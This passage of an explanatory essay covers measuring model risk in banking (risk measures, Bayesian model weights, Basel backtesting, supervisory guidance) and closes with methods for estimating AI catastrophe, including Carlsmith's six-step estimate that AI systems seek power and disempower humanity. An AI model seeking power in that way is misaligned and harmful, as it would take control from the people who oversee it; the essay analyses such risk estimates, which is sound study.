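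| | Benchmark 34 (base model) | Benchmark 27 (weighted average) | Benchmark 59 (nested ES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model risk | −7 | 0 | −32 |
| Model VaR, worst 20% | 0 | 7 | −25 |
| Model ES, worst 20% | 25 | 32 | 0 |
| Benchmark plus model ES | 59 | 59 | 59 |

Expected model risk is negative in the first column because the base model is more cautious than the weighted average of all three models. This comparison is useful, but a bank that treated the negative number as an amount of risk would conclude that uncertainty about its model had made it safer.

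### Benchmark plus model risk

Jokhadze defines the total risk of a position as the benchmark plus the model risk, ρ⁰(L) + MR(L). In the last row of the table, this total is $59 million whatever the benchmark, and that is no accident. The benchmark is a fixed sum that does not vary from model to model, so cash invariance lets it out of the brackets:

ζ(ρ⁰ − ρ) = ζ(−ρ) − ρ⁰

The first term on the right is the superposed risk measure from the previous section. Model risk is therefore the amount by which the superposed measure exceeds the benchmark.

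This is a problem for two suggestions in the thesis. The first is that a bank with a settled attitude to model risk should choose the benchmark that minimises the total, but every benchmark gives the same total if the same outer measure applies throughout. The second is to use the superposed measure itself as the benchmark, which Jokhadze presents as an effective way to divide the total into pure market risk and pure model risk. With that benchmark, all $59 million counts as market risk and model ES is zero, as the third column shows. Model ES would be zero for every position, however much the models disagreed, and it would still satisfy both axioms.

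Jokhadze also suggests the model-weighted average as a benchmark, which works better. In the second column, the bank holds $27 million for market risk averaged over the models and another $32 million because the models differ. The two layers can also use different risk measures. A bank can measure market risk with VaR, perhaps because a regulator asks for it, and apply model ES to the differences in VaR.

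### An example: normal inverse Gaussian alternatives

In an example from the thesis, a risk manager holds a share worth 100 and believes that its logarithmic return is normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3. The 95% VaR is then

100 × [1 − exp(0.1 − 0.3 × 1.645)] = 32.53

This is the benchmark. The returns in fact follow a normal inverse Gaussian distribution, which can have heavier tails than the normal and can be asymmetric. Jokhadze fixes two of its four parameters and varies the other two, α from 1 to 100 and β from −100 to 100, with α always larger than the absolute value of β. Each allowed combination of α and β is a model, and all models have equal weight.

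| | 95% VaR | 99% VaR | 95% ES | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (normal) | 32.53 | 45.00 | 40.47 | 50.29 |
| Worst-case range | 23.56 | 41.80 | 27.90 | 42.57 |
| Expected model risk | 11.59 | 9.82 | 10.96 | 9.65 |
| Model VaR, 95% | 14.99 | 16.96 | 16.55 | 18.16 |
| Model ES, 95% | 16.01 | 21.67 | 20.26 | 24.22 |

For the 95% VaR, an average alternative model requires 32.53 + 11.59 = 44.12, over a third more than the manager holds. Using model ES in place of the average brings the total to 48.54. Across the four columns, expected model risk is between 19% and 36% of the benchmark, and the worst-case range is between 69% and 93%. (The text of the thesis gives narrower bands, 19% to 34% and 72% to 85%, which do not match its own table.)

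Which figure is most exposed to model risk depends on the measure. It is the 95% VaR by expected model risk and the 99% ES by the other three measures in the table. Moving from 95% to 99% VaR raises the benchmark by more than it raises the average of the alternatives, so the average shortfall shrinks, even though the most extreme models' estimates move much further apart. A bank that wants to compare the model risk of its figures therefore has to decide first whether it cares about typical errors or large ones.

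The equal weights are illustrative, and they depend on the choice of parameters. Spreading the weights evenly over another pair, such as the variance and the skewness, would weight the same models differently and give a figure other than 11.59.

### Extra axioms for prices

Different models also give different prices for the same derivative. A pricing model calculates the price as the discounted average payoff under a probability distribution chosen to fit the market. These prices are linear, so under any one model the price of two contracts together is the sum of their separate prices. Jokhadze adds two axioms for derivative pricing.

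- **Positions that all models price alike change nothing.** Adding such a contract to a portfolio leaves its model risk as it was.
- **Subadditivity.** The model risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate model risks.

Subadditivity makes sense for prices because the problem with the two loans cannot arise. If two models give the same price for each contract, they also give the same price for the pair, because prices are linear. Combining positions can cancel differences between the models' prices but cannot add to them. Traders rely on this cancellation when they hedge volatility. A trader unsure of a share's volatility works out how much an option's value changes with it, then sells a heavily traded contract whose value changes by the same amount, so that an error about volatility roughly cancels out.

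The superposed measure for prices uses the absolute value of each difference, ζ(−|ρ − ρ⁰|), so a price that is too high counts as much as one that is too low. Expected model risk can no longer be negative, but benchmark risk and model risk no longer add up to the total. Jokhadze allows other functions in place of the absolute value, provided they are subadditive and never make a difference larger. For example, the function could count only errors in one direction, which might suit a bank that sells a product but never buys it.

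### Cont's measure and the market anchor

Cont proposed a measure of uncertainty about prices more than a decade before Jokhadze and Schmidt's axioms, and much of their approach generalises it. The measure is again a range, the highest price minus the lowest across a set of models, but it has a distinctive condition for including a model in the set. Cont starts with a list of benchmark instruments, usually heavily traded options, for which anyone can look up the price at which dealers will buy (the bid) and the price at which they will sell (the ask). A model belongs in the set only if it prices every benchmark between its bid and ask.

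Several of Cont's requirements follow from the presence of a market:

- The model uncertainty of a benchmark option is at most its bid-ask spread.
- Adding a strategy of trading in the underlying asset leaves model uncertainty unchanged. If such trading can reproduce a payoff whichever model is right, then the payoff has no model uncertainty at all.
- If a fixed portfolio of benchmark options reproduces the payoff, its model uncertainty is at most the uncertainty about the cost of buying that portfolio.
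- Mixing positions does not add model uncertainty (convexity).

Jokhadze notes that the bid-ask condition resembles the first of the thesis's two axioms, and treats Cont's rule about model-free hedges as a special case of the second. Cont also expects model uncertainty to fall as more options become liquid, because each one gives traders another way to hedge without a model.

A position can have a lot of market risk and almost no model uncertainty. One of Cont's examples is the butterfly, in which a trader sells two call options with a strike price equal to the current share price and buys one with a lower strike and one with a higher strike. Its value swings with the share price, but all the options have market prices, so the trader can value it without a model.

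The opposite case is a barrier option, a call that becomes worthless if the share price ever touches a set level. Cont valued one with two models. In the first, the share price can jump, while in the second it moves continuously with a volatility that depends on time and on the price itself. Cont fitted the second model to the first so that both gave the same prices for all ordinary calls with maturities between 0.1 and 1 year and strikes within 10% of the current price. Both valued an ordinary at-the-money call at 3.54, but they valued the barrier option at 1.63 and 2.73, a difference of 1.10, or 40% of the higher price. An ordinary call's payoff depends only on the final share price, whereas the barrier option's also depends on the path the price takes, and the paths in the two models differ greatly.

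Fitting complicated models to a hundred or more option prices can be slow, so Cont offers a second version that admits models with an imperfect fit and penalises their errors. Write C_i for the market price of benchmark option i and H_i for its payoff. The upper price of a payoff X is then

sup over Q of { E_Q[X] − Σ_i |C_i − E_Q[H_i]| }

and the lower price is the infimum with the penalty added. Suppose, to extend the barrier example, that a third model valued the option at 3.20 but mispriced the benchmark calls by a total of 0.30. It would count as 2.90 and raise the top of the range from 2.73. If its errors came to 0.60, it would count as 2.60 and have no effect. At least one model in the set must fit the benchmarks exactly. *Disentangling Price, Risk and Model Risk* (2017) uses a sharp limit instead of a gradual penalty: it assigns each model a model-risk score and finds a seller's best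 price using only models whose score is below a chosen maximum.

Cont warns that without an anchor to market prices, a measure of model risk could take any value from zero to infinity. Older methods that admit every arbitrage-free pricing model often produce ranges too wide to compare usefully with market prices. The anchor also moves, because banks refit their models as option prices change. Cont leaves open how strongly the measure reacts to such changes, and a strong reaction would make model uncertainty harder to distinguish from market risk.

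### Barrieu and Scandolo's ratios

Barrieu and Scandolo return to risk figures such as VaR, but drop the currency. Their absolute measure is the highest figure in the set divided by the benchmark, minus one:

sup ρ_m / ρ⁰ − 1

With the base model as benchmark, this is 84/34 − 1 = 1.47, so the bank would need 147% more capital to cover its worst model. The relative measure is the benchmark's distance from the top of the range, as a share of the whole range:

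(sup ρ_m − ρ⁰) / (sup ρ_m − inf ρ_m)

This is 50/74 = 0.68. The ratio ranges from 0, when the benchmark is the worst case, to 1, when the benchmark is the most optimistic figure available.

Either ratio can mislead. If the bank adds $14 million in cash, the benchmark falls to $20 million and the worst case to $70 million. The shortfall is still $50 million, but the absolute measure rises from 1.47 to 2.5. The relative measure stays at 0.68, but the bank could lower it to 50/84 = 0.60 by adding a fourth model that puts ES at zero, even though the shortfall would still be $50 million.

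Barrieu and Scandolo work out both measures for a bank that trusts its estimates of the mean and standard deviation but knows nothing else about the distribution. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the highest possible VaR at level α is σ√((1 − α)/α). At 1% this is 9.95σ, compared with 2.33σ for a normal distribution, so the absolute measure is about 3.3. The highest possible ES is also 9.95σ, because in the worst case all of the worst 1% of outcomes have the same loss. The absolute measure for ES is lower, about 2.7, because the normal ES is 2.67σ, higher than the normal VaR.

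ES therefore has less model risk than VaR by this test, which surprised Barrieu and Scandolo, since people often say the opposite. Jokhadze and Purtukhia found the opposite for the DAX 30, where ES varied more than VaR from model to model. The two results are compatible because Barrieu and Scandolo compared a normal benchmark with the worst possible distribution, while Jokhadze and Purtukhia measured the spread among models fitted to the same fifty years of prices.

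The local measure is for a bank that is nearly certain of its model. It is the limit of the relative measure as the set of alternatives shrinks towards the benchmark model, and it depends heavily on how the set shrinks. If the alternatives are all the distributions within a small distance of the benchmark, by either of two standard definitions of distance, the local measure for VaR is exactly 1/2 for any continuous distribution, so it cannot tell one model from another. The other case mixes the benchmark model with a little of any distribution that has the same mean and variance. For a standardised benchmark, the local measure is then

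1 − α(1 + VaR_α²)

For a normal distribution at the 1% level, the measure is 0.94, which means that a slight contamination of the model can raise VaR far more than it can lower it.

### When every model agrees and is wrong

All of these measures compare models with one another. *A Novel Approach to Quantification of Model Risk for Practitioners* (2017) explicitly takes the relevant model risk to be the difference between two models, not a hypothetical difference between a model and the truth. The second axiom makes this choice a rule, so the bank must report no model risk if every model in the set makes the same mistake.

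Kato and Yoshiba's currency option came close to this. At the historical correlation, the worst-case range between their two models was 0.01 yen, even though one model did not include the correlation.

The second axiom is easiest to defend for the contracts that motivated it. Models agree about a heavily traded option because banks have fitted them to its market price, and a bank can buy or sell at that price whether or not any of the models is true. But the formal definition covers any position on which the models agree, including when they agree because their builders used the same data, copied the same assumption or left out the same event. The three models in the example all leave out losses above $100 million.

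Agreement between models is better evidence when they reached it independently. In *Model Risk in Portfolio Optimization*, Purtukhia and Jokhadze (2025) describe a system in which programs based on different market models each propose a portfolio, and they call agreement among structurally distinct models "a practical notion of robustness". But the programs also generate artificial market data. In the next round, every model learns from a mixture of that data and the real prices, and the system discards models that fit the mixture badly. Some of the final agreement could therefore come from the models having learned from one another. Purtukhia and Jokhadze leave empirical tests for later work.

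If all of a bank's models share an error, the bank can reveal it only by adding a model without that error, so somebody has to think of that model first.

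## How banks weight, test and charge for their models

The weights of 50%, 40% and 10% in the three-model example were assumed. A bank that uses a superposed risk measure needs weights it can defend, and the usual way to get them is Bayesian. The bank gives each model a starting weight, then revises it according to how well the model predicted what happened.

### From prior to posterior weights

The starting weight π(m) of a model m is its prior. The likelihood P(y | m) is the probability that the model gave to the observed data y. The revised weight, or posterior, is

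μ(m | y) = P(y | m) π(m) / Σ P(y | k) π(k), summed over all models k in M

Suppose the bank has no view about which of the three models is right and gives each a prior of one third. Over the next 16 trading days, it loses $10 million on one day and nothing on the other 15.

| | Calm model | Base model | Crisis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.96¹⁵ × 0.03 = 0.0163 | 0.90¹⁵ × 0.06 = 0.0124 | 0.80¹⁵ × 0.10 = 0.0035 |
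| Posterior weight | 51% | 38% | 11% |

These happen to be close to the weights used so far. If the portfolio loses $100 million on the 17th day, the calm model's weight falls to zero permanently, because that model gave such a loss zero probability. The crisis model's weight rises to 53%, and the model-weighted ES increases from $27 million to $61 million.

The first 16 days included no large loss, yet they cut the crisis model's weight by two thirds, mainly because that model also predicts more small losses than the bank saw. If two models agreed about small losses but gave the $100 million loss daily probabilities of 0.1% and 0.4%, the same 16 days would move them from equal weights to about 51% and 49%. A bank therefore learns about large losses from ordinary days mainly through the link that the model's builder has assumed between small and large losses.

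### Simulation that moves between classes

Models usually come in classes, such as all normal distributions or all Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails. The bank then needs a prior Π for each class Λ and, within the class, a prior π for its parameters θ. The posterior weight of a class is proportional to

Π(Λ) ∫ P(y | Λ, θ) π(θ | Λ) dθ

The integral is the average likelihood over the class, so a class can lose weight because its prior includes many parameter values that predict badly, even if another value fits very well.

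With twenty or more parameters, this integral is too hard to compute directly. Jokhadze uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the models that visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, a program at θ proposes a move to θ′ and accepts it with probability

min{1, [P(y | θ′) π(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [P(y | θ) π(θ) q(θ′ | θ)]}

where q(θ′ | θ) is the density with which it proposes θ′ from θ. If it rejects the move, the walk stays where it is. Only the ratio of two posterior weights matters, so the troublesome denominator in Bayes' formula cancels.

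This version cannot move between classes with different numbers of parameters, but Peter Green's 1995 reversible-jump method can. When the walk enters a larger class, the program draws the missing parameters at random, and when the walk returns, the program drops them. The acceptance probability includes a correction for the change of variables. The share of steps in each class then estimates that class's weight. In theory, the shares are right if the walk is long enough, but Jokhadze notes that no mathematical method gives the exact number of steps needed.

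### The index portfolio

Jokhadze applied this method to an imaginary investment of EUR 1,000, split equally among the DAX 30, S&P 500, FTSE 100 and Nikkei 225 share indices and the S&P GSCI commodity index. The data were daily prices from January 2010 to April 2018, converted into euros. Jokhadze chose indices, which move less than individual shares, partly to keep attention on the model instead of the market.

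Large moves in these indices tend to follow other large moves, so both classes of model let volatility and correlations change from day to day. The shocks that drive the returns are normal in one class and Student's t in the other. The normal class has 22 parameters, and the t class adds one more, the degrees of freedom, which controls how heavy the tails are. The program draws this extra parameter from its prior when it jumps to the t class, so the acceptance ratio reduces to a ratio of likelihoods. The walk ran for 250 million steps, of which Jokhadze discarded the first 225 million.

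The normal and t classes started with equal prior weights and ended with weights of 0.138 and 0.862. Because the priors were equal, the resulting odds of 6.2 in favour of the t class are also the Bayes factor. The thesis prints the fraction upside down but gives the right value. Jokhadze calls this strong evidence, though the normal class still has about a one in seven chance after more than eight years of daily prices.

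Each simulated model has its own risk figures for the next day:

| EUR | 95% VaR | 99% VaR | 95% ES | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-weighted average | 24.0 | 39.7 | 33.3 | 49.6 |
| Standard deviation across models | 6.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Lowest | 13.7 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 22.4 |
| Highest (worst case) | 57.1 | 91.1 | 82.5 | 130.5 |

The model-weighted 99% expected shortfall is about 5% of the investment, and the worst case is about 13%. As in the DAX 30 simulations, the worst case is only the highest figure the run happened to produce.

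Jokhadze's thesis concludes that measures further into the tail are more sensitive to the choice of model. This is true in euros, where the standard deviation rises from 6.5 for 95% VaR to 8.8 for 99% ES, but as a share of the average it falls from 27% to 18%. The thesis also says that the figures become more skewed further into the tail, but in its table they become less skewed. Jokhadze and Purtukhia's DAX 30 study also found more variation at 99% than at 95%.

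*Model Risk of Expected Shortfall* (Lazar and Zhang, 2019) reached a different result by measuring model risk as the smallest amount a bank must add to its forecasts for them to pass a set of tests against actual returns. On Dow Jones data from 1900 to 2017, ES over the worst 2.5% of days needed smaller corrections than VaR at 1%. These two figures are almost equal for a normal distribution, so the comparison is made at a similar depth in the tail. The result counts against the idea that ES is always the more fragile measure, but it does not contradict the finding that the euro spread grows further into the tail.

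### Backtesting: counting the exceptions

Posterior weights always add up to 100%, even if every model in the set performs badly. Backtesting can expose a set of bad models because it compares their forecasts with actual outcomes.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, sets the global standard for banks that calculate market-risk capital with their own models. It binds a bank only once the bank's country has adopted it. Every day the bank forecasts its one-day 99% VaR, and any day with a larger loss counts as an exception. The bank counts exceptions once using its actual trading result and again using the result it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, then uses the higher count. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions.

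| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 or 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chance that models of different quality pass, on the assumption that exceptions on different days are independent:

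| Share of days on which the loss stays within VaR | Average exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of avoiding red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 99.97% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 45.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.5% |

In the three-model example, the base model gives a 99% VaR of $20 million. If the crisis model is right, losses exceed that on 4% of days, and the bank has only a 2.7% chance of staying in the green zone for a year. But if losses exceed a model's VaR twice as often as they should, the bank has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving it. The Basel Committee accepts that no single cut-off makes both errors unlikely, and created the amber zone for results that could come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

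Like VaR itself, the count doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the limit. It also doesn't show whether the exceptions came one after another, which would suggest that the model adjusts too slowly when market conditions change.

The backtest also does not check the figure that determines the bank's capital, which is now an expected shortfall (ES) over longer holding periods. It checks a one-day value at risk (VaR) instead. The Basel Committee keeps the test to one day because a large bank's positions change so much over several days that comparing the estimate with actual results would mean little.

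Individual trading desks face looser limits. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%. Both limits are 4.8 times the average number for an accurate model. The desk must also pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the daily results implied by its risk model with those from the system it uses to value its trades. For the green zone, the Basel Committee requires a rank correlation above 0.80 between the two series and a close match between their distributions. The test can detect when a risk model leaves out something the valuation system includes, such as the correlation missing from Kato and Yoshiba's Black-Scholes price, but it can't detect anything that both systems omit.

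### Validation, inventories and the supervisors

Supervisors also want people who did not build a model to examine it. The main US guidance on this was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance and several related documents, including a handbook for bank examiners.

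The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps most of the practices that banks had developed. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. Validators assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its results with real outcomes, and later check whether it still works as markets and products change. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the guidance recommends using outcomes to test that judgement.

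Banks also keep a model inventory, a record of the models they use or are developing. Jokhadze cites a McKinsey estimate that the number of models at financial institutions grows by 10% to 25% a year. Different departments build their own models, and rules against insider trading and conflicts of interest forbid some departments to exchange information. An inventory can help a bank see that several models depend on the same data or assumption. The Federal Reserve treats this shared dependence as a separate risk because one mistake could affect many results at once. Measures of disagreement between models cannot detect this risk.

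The new guidance is less demanding than the 2011 version. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 version stated no size threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes. Under the new guidance, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on model risk, particularly on how banks use AI.

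The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has its own five principles for managing model risk. It published them in supervisory statement SS1/23, and they took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate regulatory capital with internal models.

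Independent validators can find coding errors and unsuitable uses of a model, but they cannot supply missing data. The Federal Reserve warns that material model risk can remain after rigorous validation.

### Capital and valuation charges

The Basel multiplier is partly a charge for model risk. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If returns are normally distributed, a bank has to raise its VaR by about 13% to get back to 99%, and the multiplier rises by the same 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceptions suggest 96% coverage, which requires an increase of 33%, and the multiplier again rises by the same percentage, from 1.50 to 2.00. The Basel Committee says that concern about fat tails also influenced the multiplier's increases, but those increases are almost exactly what normal returns would require. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees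 of freedom, the bank would need to raise its VaR by about 25% after five exceptions and 61% after ten.

*Model Risk and Regulatory Capital* (Kerkhof, Melenberg and Schumacher, 2002) proposed a separate capital charge for model risk. A bank starts from its usual model, the nominal model, and collects the alternatives that its data cannot rule out at a chosen confidence level. The charge is the highest risk figure among these models minus the nominal figure. For the three models used here, with the base model as nominal, the charge would be $84 million − $34 million = $50 million.

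They divide the charge into one part for estimation risk, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters, and an extra part for misspecification risk, which is uncertainty about its structure. To see how much each matters, they applied several versions of a 99% VaR to the S&P 500 from 1981 to 2001 and to the pound-dollar exchange rate from 1986 to 2001. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% VaR on 1% of days.

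| Version of 99% VaR | S&P 500: days exceeded | Pound-dollar: days exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Normal model plus estimation risk | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Distribution taken from past returns | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Worst case around that distribution | 1.0% | 0.6% |

For the S&P 500, allowing for estimation risk alone still left far too many exceptions. In simulations where they knew the true model, Lazar and Zhang also found that using the wrong form of model caused a larger average error than estimation did. When they fitted a model of the correct form to 1,000 days of simulated returns, the average error in expected shortfall (ES) was close to zero. When they used a simpler volatility model of the wrong form, ES over the worst 2.5% of days averaged 26.3%, against a true value of 28.5%.

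Kerkhof and colleagues also expressed their worst case as a multiple of the normal VaR. A factor of 2 comfortably covered model risk for the S&P 500 at 95% confidence, and a factor of 1.6 did so for the exchange rate. The Basel multiplier at the time was between 3 and 4, so model risk could account for a good part of it. Current multipliers are lower but apply to a different risk figure, so they are not directly comparable.

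They preferred the worst case to Bayesian weights because they thought choosing a prior was difficult and arbitrary. But their method builds its alternatives from past returns, so the resulting charge covers the risk of having too little data or assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of returns, but not the risk that the future differs from the past.

Jokhadze would apply a worst-case capital charge only to medium-sized institutions with simple portfolios and no staff to monitor model risk. Under the same proposal, large banks would hold capital equal to the model-weighted figure for market risk, plus model VaR or model ES.

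European Union law requires banks to deduct from their capital the gap between the value they report for a position and a more cautious "prudent" value. The law lists model risk among the reasons for caution. Under Delegated Regulation 2016/101, a bank must value the position with a range of plausible models where it can. The prudent value is the point in that range at which the bank is 90% confident that it could exit the position at that price or better. This is close to superposed VaR over the worst 10% of the model weight, with the bank's confidence in place of explicit weights. If the bank cannot produce such a range, it relies on expert judgement.

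Under one of the permitted formulas, the bank adds up these adjustments and deducts only half the total. Halving makes sense if the bank's valuation errors are largely unrelated, but half may be too little if many positions depend on the same wrong assumption, because those errors will occur together.

### How far models disagree in a crisis

Both charges use a spread of model results that the bank calculates today. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) shows how quickly that spread can change. It compares six methods that banks commonly use to forecast VaR, from a simple moving average of volatility to extreme value theory, on the same assets and the same days. Its risk ratio is the highest of the six 99% VaR forecasts divided by the lowest.

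| Period | Highest risk ratio for the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 1980 recession | 2.05 |
| 1987 crash | 9.52 |
| 1990 recession | 2.06 |
| 1998 Russian and LTCM crisis | 4.73 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 |
| 2008 recession | 6.74 |

The ratio of the highest to the lowest VaR estimate averaged 1.76 from 1974 to 2012. At its peak in 1987, a bank using one standard method could have reported a VaR of $10 million while a bank with the same portfolio but a different method reported $95 million. The ratio could be higher for individual companies, and it reached 13.89 for the insurer AIG during the 2008 recession.

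To check that this was not limited to a few assets, Danielsson and colleagues built 1,000 random portfolios from the 100 largest American financial institutions. Disagreement between the models was significantly higher in the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2008 than in the year before each. They also found that a rise in the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, helped to predict later disagreement, but disagreement did not help to predict the VIX.

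The methods disagree after a large loss partly because some raise their forecasts within days, whereas others give equal weight to the last 1,000 days and barely move. No method always gave the highest or lowest forecast, so a bank could not fix the problem by picking the most cautious one in advance. Banks had adopted all six largely because they performed well in calm markets, which may also be why the six agree so well in those markets.

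The rules can add to the disagreement. Danielsson and colleagues tested 2013 proposals to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% ES and to estimate it from overlapping ten-day periods. The average ratio for the S&P 500 rose from 1.76 to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the overlapping periods, in which one extreme day is counted ten times. The move to ES contributed only moderately.

### What the tests can say about extreme losses

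Banks can test forecasts of ordinary bad days fairly well, because losses beyond a 99% daily VaR should happen two or three times a year. Danielsson and colleagues argue that a model meant for crises should use probabilities that match how often crises actually occur, but crises are so rare that banks can hardly test forecasts at those probabilities.

Suppose one model puts the annual chance of a market collapse at 1% and another puts it at 2%. The probability of fifty years without a collapse is 61% under the first model and 36% under the second. If the models start with equal weights, fifty such years change the weights to 62% and 38%, so half a century of data does little to distinguish them. Adding more banks or shares to the data helps less than it seems to, because a crisis hits most of them at once and the extra losses are not independent evidence.

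Extreme value theory is one way to extrapolate. In the DAX 30 study, Jokhadze and Purtukhia fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 10% of daily moves since 1970, after adjusting for changes in volatility. This gave them far more data than the few crashes in that period. But they pooled rises with falls, which assumes that both have tails of the same shape. Any estimate beyond the largest recorded move also assumes that this shape continues.

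Danielsson and colleagues doubt that more historical data would solve the problem. They argue that market participants create crises through their reactions to one another and their efforts to get around risk controls, whereas standard models treat a crisis as a shock from outside the market. Traders and regulators also learn from each crisis and change what they do, so data from the last one may describe a market that no longer exists.

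## How estimates of AI catastrophe are made, and what can test them

A bank that doubts its estimate of a once-in-a-century loss can study the smaller losses it makes every month. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record. The distribution they need has only one parameter, the probability p that the catastrophe happens, so two forecasters who give different values of p have different models. They differ more in how they arrive at p, and each method has its own sources of error.

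### Surveys and forecasting groups

The quickest way to get an estimate is to ask people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, and specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. The concerned group consisted of eleven specialists, while the eleven sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

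The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. According to its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group put this at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe usually means either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so both figures include such a collapse as well as extinction. They exclude a disaster that kills millions without causing either.

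The higher figure is more than 160 times the lower one, whereas VaR forecasts for AIG during the 2008 recession differed by at most a factor of 14. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group changed its view significantly after hearing the other's arguments. They disagreed mainly about the long-term future of AI and which side had the burden of proof. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

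Disagreement about which claims need strong evidence is closer to structural uncertainty than to parameter uncertainty. People who disagree about whether a rate is 2% or 3% can look for more data. But if one person thinks a claim of catastrophe needs very strong evidence, and another thinks a claim of safety does, they can read the same data without either changing their mind.

The institute chose its participants because they disagreed, so the equal size of the groups doesn't reflect how many specialists hold each view and can't be used to set model weights. The combined estimate also depends on the averaging method. For example, a plain average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, while the geometric average of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

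In a survey, each respondent's judgement is the model, and nobody else can inspect it. The wording of the question can also affect the answer, as it did in a survey on existential risk that the same institute published in 2023.

### Arguments in steps

Splitting an argument into steps lets other people check each one. The best-known early example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, released in 2021. It uses six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, to estimate the chance that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070.

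| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that stay within their makers' intentions are much harder to build than ones that do not but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
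| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but modest changes to the probabilities change it a lot. Lowering each probability by a fifth would reduce the product to 1.3%, and raising each by a fifth, with the last capped at 100%, would increase it to 13%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

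Here the chain of six steps serves as the model. A critic can accept five of the numbers and dispute the sixth, which is an advantage over a survey. But the chain describes only one route to catastrophe, and none of its steps would cover a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic. Its reasoning could also contain a mistake that no change to the six numbers would correct.

### Scenario models with numbers attached

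Engineers have long multiplied probabilities in this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke nuclear accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. The method works well when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but they can't do that for AI systems because people use them for almost anything.

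*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to AI in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, applies it to attackers who use AI for hacking. The team is based mostly at the research organisation SaferAI.

1. **Choose scenarios.** A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories in the methodology allow 560 combinations. For hacking, the team kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It favoured attacks that were already common and dropped unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those where AI would make little difference.
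2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is a product of the chances of completing each necessary step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking tactics.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The team used past incidents and asked a specialist to review each scenario. To check that such a review was worth something, it secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
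4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** The team used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. **Estimate what AI adds.** Experts say how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. Then they discuss their answers and estimate again.
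6. **Combine the estimates.** A simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the expected annual loss. It repeats this many times.

The calculation in each run is

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k) × damage

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of completing each step, given success at the one before.

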